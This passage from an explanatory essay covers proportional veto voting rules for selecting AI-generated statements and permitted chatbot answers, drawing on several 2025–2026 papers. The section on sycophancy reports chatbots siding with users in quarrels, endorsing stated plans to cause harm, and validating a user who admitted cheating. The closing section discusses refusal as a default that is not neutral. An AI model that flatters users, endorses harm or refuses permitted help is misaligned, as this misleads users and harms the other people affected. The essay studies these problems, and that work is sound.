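A proportional veto cannot cause gridlock by itself, because at least one option always survives. It also gives the status quo no special protection, since groups can block "change nothing" like any other option and can choose it only if it is on the list. The method therefore suits decisions that somebody has to make anyway, such as which of several statements to publish, better than decisions about whether to act at all.

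### Choosing a statement that a divided group can accept

The Habermas machine, an AI system that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, drafts group statements from the opinions of a discussion group's members. It chooses among the drafts with the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares them in pairs by majority. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object that this rule can let a slight majority override everyone else. They propose choosing a statement from the proportional veto core instead.

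An AI system can write a practically unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure a "share of the options" by the probability that the system produces them. Suppose it writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and insults a minority 1 per cent of the time. If that minority is 5 per cent of the voters, it can block any statement when its members prefer more than 95 per cent of the system's output to it. They prefer 99 per cent of the output to the insult, so they can block it. Under the Schulze method, the insult would win if a slight majority preferred it and everyone saw the neutral versions as interchangeable.

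With an unlimited list, there may always be another statement that everybody likes better, and the core can then be empty. Chooi and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, written ε (epsilon). A group blocks a statement only if the share of output that all its members prefer is greater than

1 − (the group's share of the voters) + ε.

When ε is 0.1, a group with 30 per cent of the voters can veto a statement only if it prefers more than 80 per cent of the output to that statement. The surviving statements then always make up at least a share ε of the output. The smallest ε at which a statement survives measures how far it falls short of common ground, and zero is the best score.

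Their method for finding a surviving statement is simple:

1. Have the AI system write a set of statements.
2. Pick a voter at random and remove the remaining statement that this voter likes least.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

Apart from a slowly growing factor, the number of statements needed rises with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε roughly quadruples it. The number does not depend on how many voters there are, so the method can be used for a whole country. But for a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent certainty, the formula gives about 10,800 statements and almost as many questions, in each of which a voter picks the statement they like least from up to 10,800. If voters compare only two statements at a time, this takes about 58 million comparisons.

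Chooi and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the growth with 1/ε² in the worst case. The difficulty lies in recognising a good statement, because thirty statements are enough to include an acceptable one with 95 per cent probability.

Much smaller samples worked well in their experiments. For each of six political topics, the language model GPT-5 mini role-played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all the statements from each person's point of view. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then measured its choice against all 100 of each. The table shows the average ε in percentage points for the three most polarising topics.

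| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Borda count (points for each rank) | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Schulze method | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 |

The rules were scored by a veto standard, so the veto rule was likely to win, and the other rows are more informative. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, probably because it ignores what people rank last. The Schulze method came within about one percentage point of the veto rule, so the case against it depends more on how it could treat a minority than on its usual results here.

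A GPT model also wrote its own common-ground statement. When it was given only the topic, its statement on abortion scored 1.03 for the mixed population but 27.75 when all the voters were conservatives. With those conservative voters, the veto rule scored 0.13 and a random statement scored 17.51. The model seems to have used a fixed version of common ground that fitted the general population better than this group.

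Some decisions select several options that all bind everyone, such as a code of guidelines or the points in a joint statement. For these, Aziz and colleagues let a group demand that some of the options it dislikes be left out, even if it can't exclude them all. They proved that an acceptable set always exists. However, checking whether a given set is acceptable is computationally hard in general, so outsiders may struggle to audit a large code.

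### Deciding which answers to permit

A company that sets limits for a chatbot doesn't need a single best answer. It needs to know which answers are acceptable, and there may be several or none. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study this kind of choice. Each voter ranks the options and also says which ones are acceptable. The paper gives three grounds for excluding an option:

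- **Too little support:** not enough voters approve of it.
- **Harm to a minority:** permitting it would come at a disproportionate cost to some group.
- **A decisively better option:** for example, everyone approves of another option, while some voters reject this one.

Moulin's rule addresses harm to a minority, but it uses only rankings and can select an option that no voter approves of. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three voters and four options. One voter approves of *b* and *c*, another of *b* and *d*, and the third of *c* and *d*. Moulin's rule lets each voter block their last choice alone. If each ranks *a* third, above the other option they don't approve of, this removes *d*, *c* and *b* and leaves *a*. Halpern and colleagues designed a rule that avoids this for ballots that record only approvals.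 For instance, when every voter approves of at least half the options, any group of more than half the voters includes someone who approves of the winner.

Dong and colleagues keep the rankings but let only people who disapprove of an option help to block it. An option with little support can still survive this change if its many opponents are too divided to block it. Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, therefore divides the size of a blocking group by the number of people who approve of the option, rather than by the number of voters. Suppose 60 of 100 voters approve of an answer and 30 of the others want to block it. Their weight is 30/60, or a half, so they must agree that more than 50 per cent of the answers are better, instead of the 70 per cent required when the group is measured against all 100 voters. If 51 voters disapprove and 49 approve, the 51 can block the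 answer even if they don't agree on which answers are better.

The change matters little for small groups but a lot for large ones. The table shows roughly what share of the options a united group can exclude even if everyone else approves of them.

| Group's share of the voters | Proportional veto | Approval-weighted veto |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% |
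| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on 319 sets of four AI answers to ethical questions, from a dataset that OpenAI researchers collected. People had ranked the answers and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 of the sets, a rule that permitted every answer with majority approval let through at least one that a minority was entitled to block. In 52, the proportional veto, limited to those who disapproved, let through answers that fewer than half the voters approved of. The approval-weighted rule did neither, as its definition guarantees.

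These results show that the conflict between majority support and minority protection arises with real opinions about AI answers. They are less informative about small minorities, because with only four answers to choose from, a group needs more than a quarter of the voters to block even its last choice. A religious minority of 5 per cent would therefore have no protection. The researchers also counted every unmarked answer as approved, although some people may not have bothered to mark answers they disliked.

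It is harder to justify vetoing an answer because a decisively better one exists. In 175 of the sets, at least one answer had everyone's approval, and in 132 of these the approval-weighted rule also permitted answers that did not. Dong and colleagues can remove those with a further filter. But whenever a unanimously approved answer exists, this filter lets any one person veto the others. It seems excessive to forbid an answer that 99 of 100 people accept just because all 100 accept another one.

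### Advice that imagined people would accept

Chatbots tend to side with users who ask about a quarrel. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, tried to correct this by giving vetoes to the other people involved. One objection is enough for a veto, so these vetoes are not proportional to group size. A language model simulates the other people, and their vetoes affect only how the researchers train it.

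The model first lists people whom the user's behaviour might affect and keeps the three most relevant. It then writes ten responses. A copy of the model judges whether each response is acceptable, on behalf of the user and each of the three people. The researchers train the model to prefer responses that all four accept over responses that any of them vetoes.

Training cut the rate at which four models endorsed stated intentions to cause harm from 34.4 to 3.4 per cent on average, counting only responses that openly endorsed or criticised the plan. It also cut the rate at which the models sided with users whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, from 75.0 to 34.1 per cent. The vetoes themselves seem to have mattered, because one model, Qwen3-8B, endorsed harmful plans about as often as before when it was trained on the responses it simply preferred.

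The training also led to more undeserved criticism. On the Reddit cases, the trained Qwen3-8B more often blamed people whom the forum had cleared, although its verdicts were more accurate overall. When it read both sides' accounts of the same quarrel, it blamed both narrators about as often as it excused both. Further training could make it harsher. On general advice questions, it endorsed the user 83 per cent of the time after one round, 70 per cent after two and 45 per cent after three, while people did so about half the time. The vetoes did not indicate when to stop training, so the researchers chose the settings by comparing the model's answers with human ones.

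The partners, colleagues and neighbours who cast vetoes in this study were all imagined by the model. They may reflect its stereotypes, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge, and another language model scored the results. The method also ran into deadlock, a familiar problem with unanimity. Given the same instructions, a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, imagined people who vetoed every response, which left nothing to learn from until the researchers had the instructions adjusted. The results are good evidence that simulated objections can make a model less flattering, but not that the people affected would accept its advice.

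### Who supplies the options

The result of a proportional veto depends heavily on which options are on the list. In the example with seven and three voters, adding three near-copies of *a* brings the number of options to eight. The three voters can now block two options, and they block two versions of *a*. The seven can block five, including *b* and another version of *a*. One version of *a* remains, so the majority now gets almost exactly what it wanted, even though no voter's preferences have changed.

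The rule for AI statements has the same weakness. If voters split evenly between two statements and the system writes the first 51 per cent of the time, supporters of the first can block the second, but not the reverse. Whoever trains or instructs the system can therefore influence the result without casting a vote, much as an agenda setter can in a legislature. But because blocking power depends on how often the system writes a statement, a small minority can block a rare insult. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest generating them from the viewpoints of randomly chosen voters. That seems fairer than relying on a company's default model, but someone still has to decide who counts as a voter and how to describe voters' views.

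### Strategic voting

Voters may also gain by hiding their preferences. Suppose Ana ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z* and Ben ranks them *y*, *x*, *z*. Ana strikes first. If she strikes *z*, her last choice, Ben strikes *x* and *y* wins. If she strikes *y* instead, Ben strikes *z* to avoid his own last choice, and *x* wins. But if they strike at the same time and both try this, Ana strikes *y*, Ben strikes *x*, and *z* wins, though both rank it last.

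Dong and colleagues assume that voters are honest and leave strategic voting to later research. Their rule gives people a reason to exaggerate their objections, because only those who call an answer unacceptable can help block it. People who rate answers for a small payment may not bother, but a campaign group might if it knows its ratings will shape a widely used chatbot. Simulated voters avoid this problem, but real people then have no say in the preferences the model assigns to them.

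### Who counts as affected

A proportional veto partly avoids Calhoun's problem of choosing which interests deserve a veto, because any large enough group of voters with similar rankings can use it without official recognition. But it protects only people who take part, and the users who rate a chatbot's answers may not include the people those answers affect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to include such people, but let the model choose them. In one example, a user asks whether it is all right to have AI write their assigned reviews for an academic conference. The model keeps the researchers who wrote the papers, the organiser who oversees the reviews, and the user's partner, and drops others such as the user's adviser. Each person it keeps gets the same veto, although the researchers have far more at stake than the partner. A proportional rule would not solve this, because it depends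 on how many people object, not on how much the decision affects them.

### Is refusing to answer neutral?

Rules like those of Dong and colleagues can exclude every answer, and their paper leaves what to do in that case to a later decision. The obvious fallback for a chatbot is to refuse, which would make refusal the reversion point. A group that preferred refusal to every answer would then have no reason to compromise.

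The closest evidence comes from a comparison model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained to take no side. It almost never openly endorsed or criticised a harmful plan, but it accepted users' framing and validated their emotions much more often than the model trained on vetoes. When someone admitted cheating on a partner, it responded with "Your feelings are valid" and did not address the cheating. Users can easily take such a reply as approval.

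None of these papers tests outright refusal, but it is reasonable to infer that refusal isn't neutral either. Refusing to tell a tenant how to challenge an eviction helps the landlord, and refusing to tell someone how to track a former partner protects the partner. One solution, again an inference, would be to add refusal to the list of responses that people can rank and block. Moulin's rule would then always leave at least one response, possibly the refusal itself, but a rule that also required majority approval might leave none.
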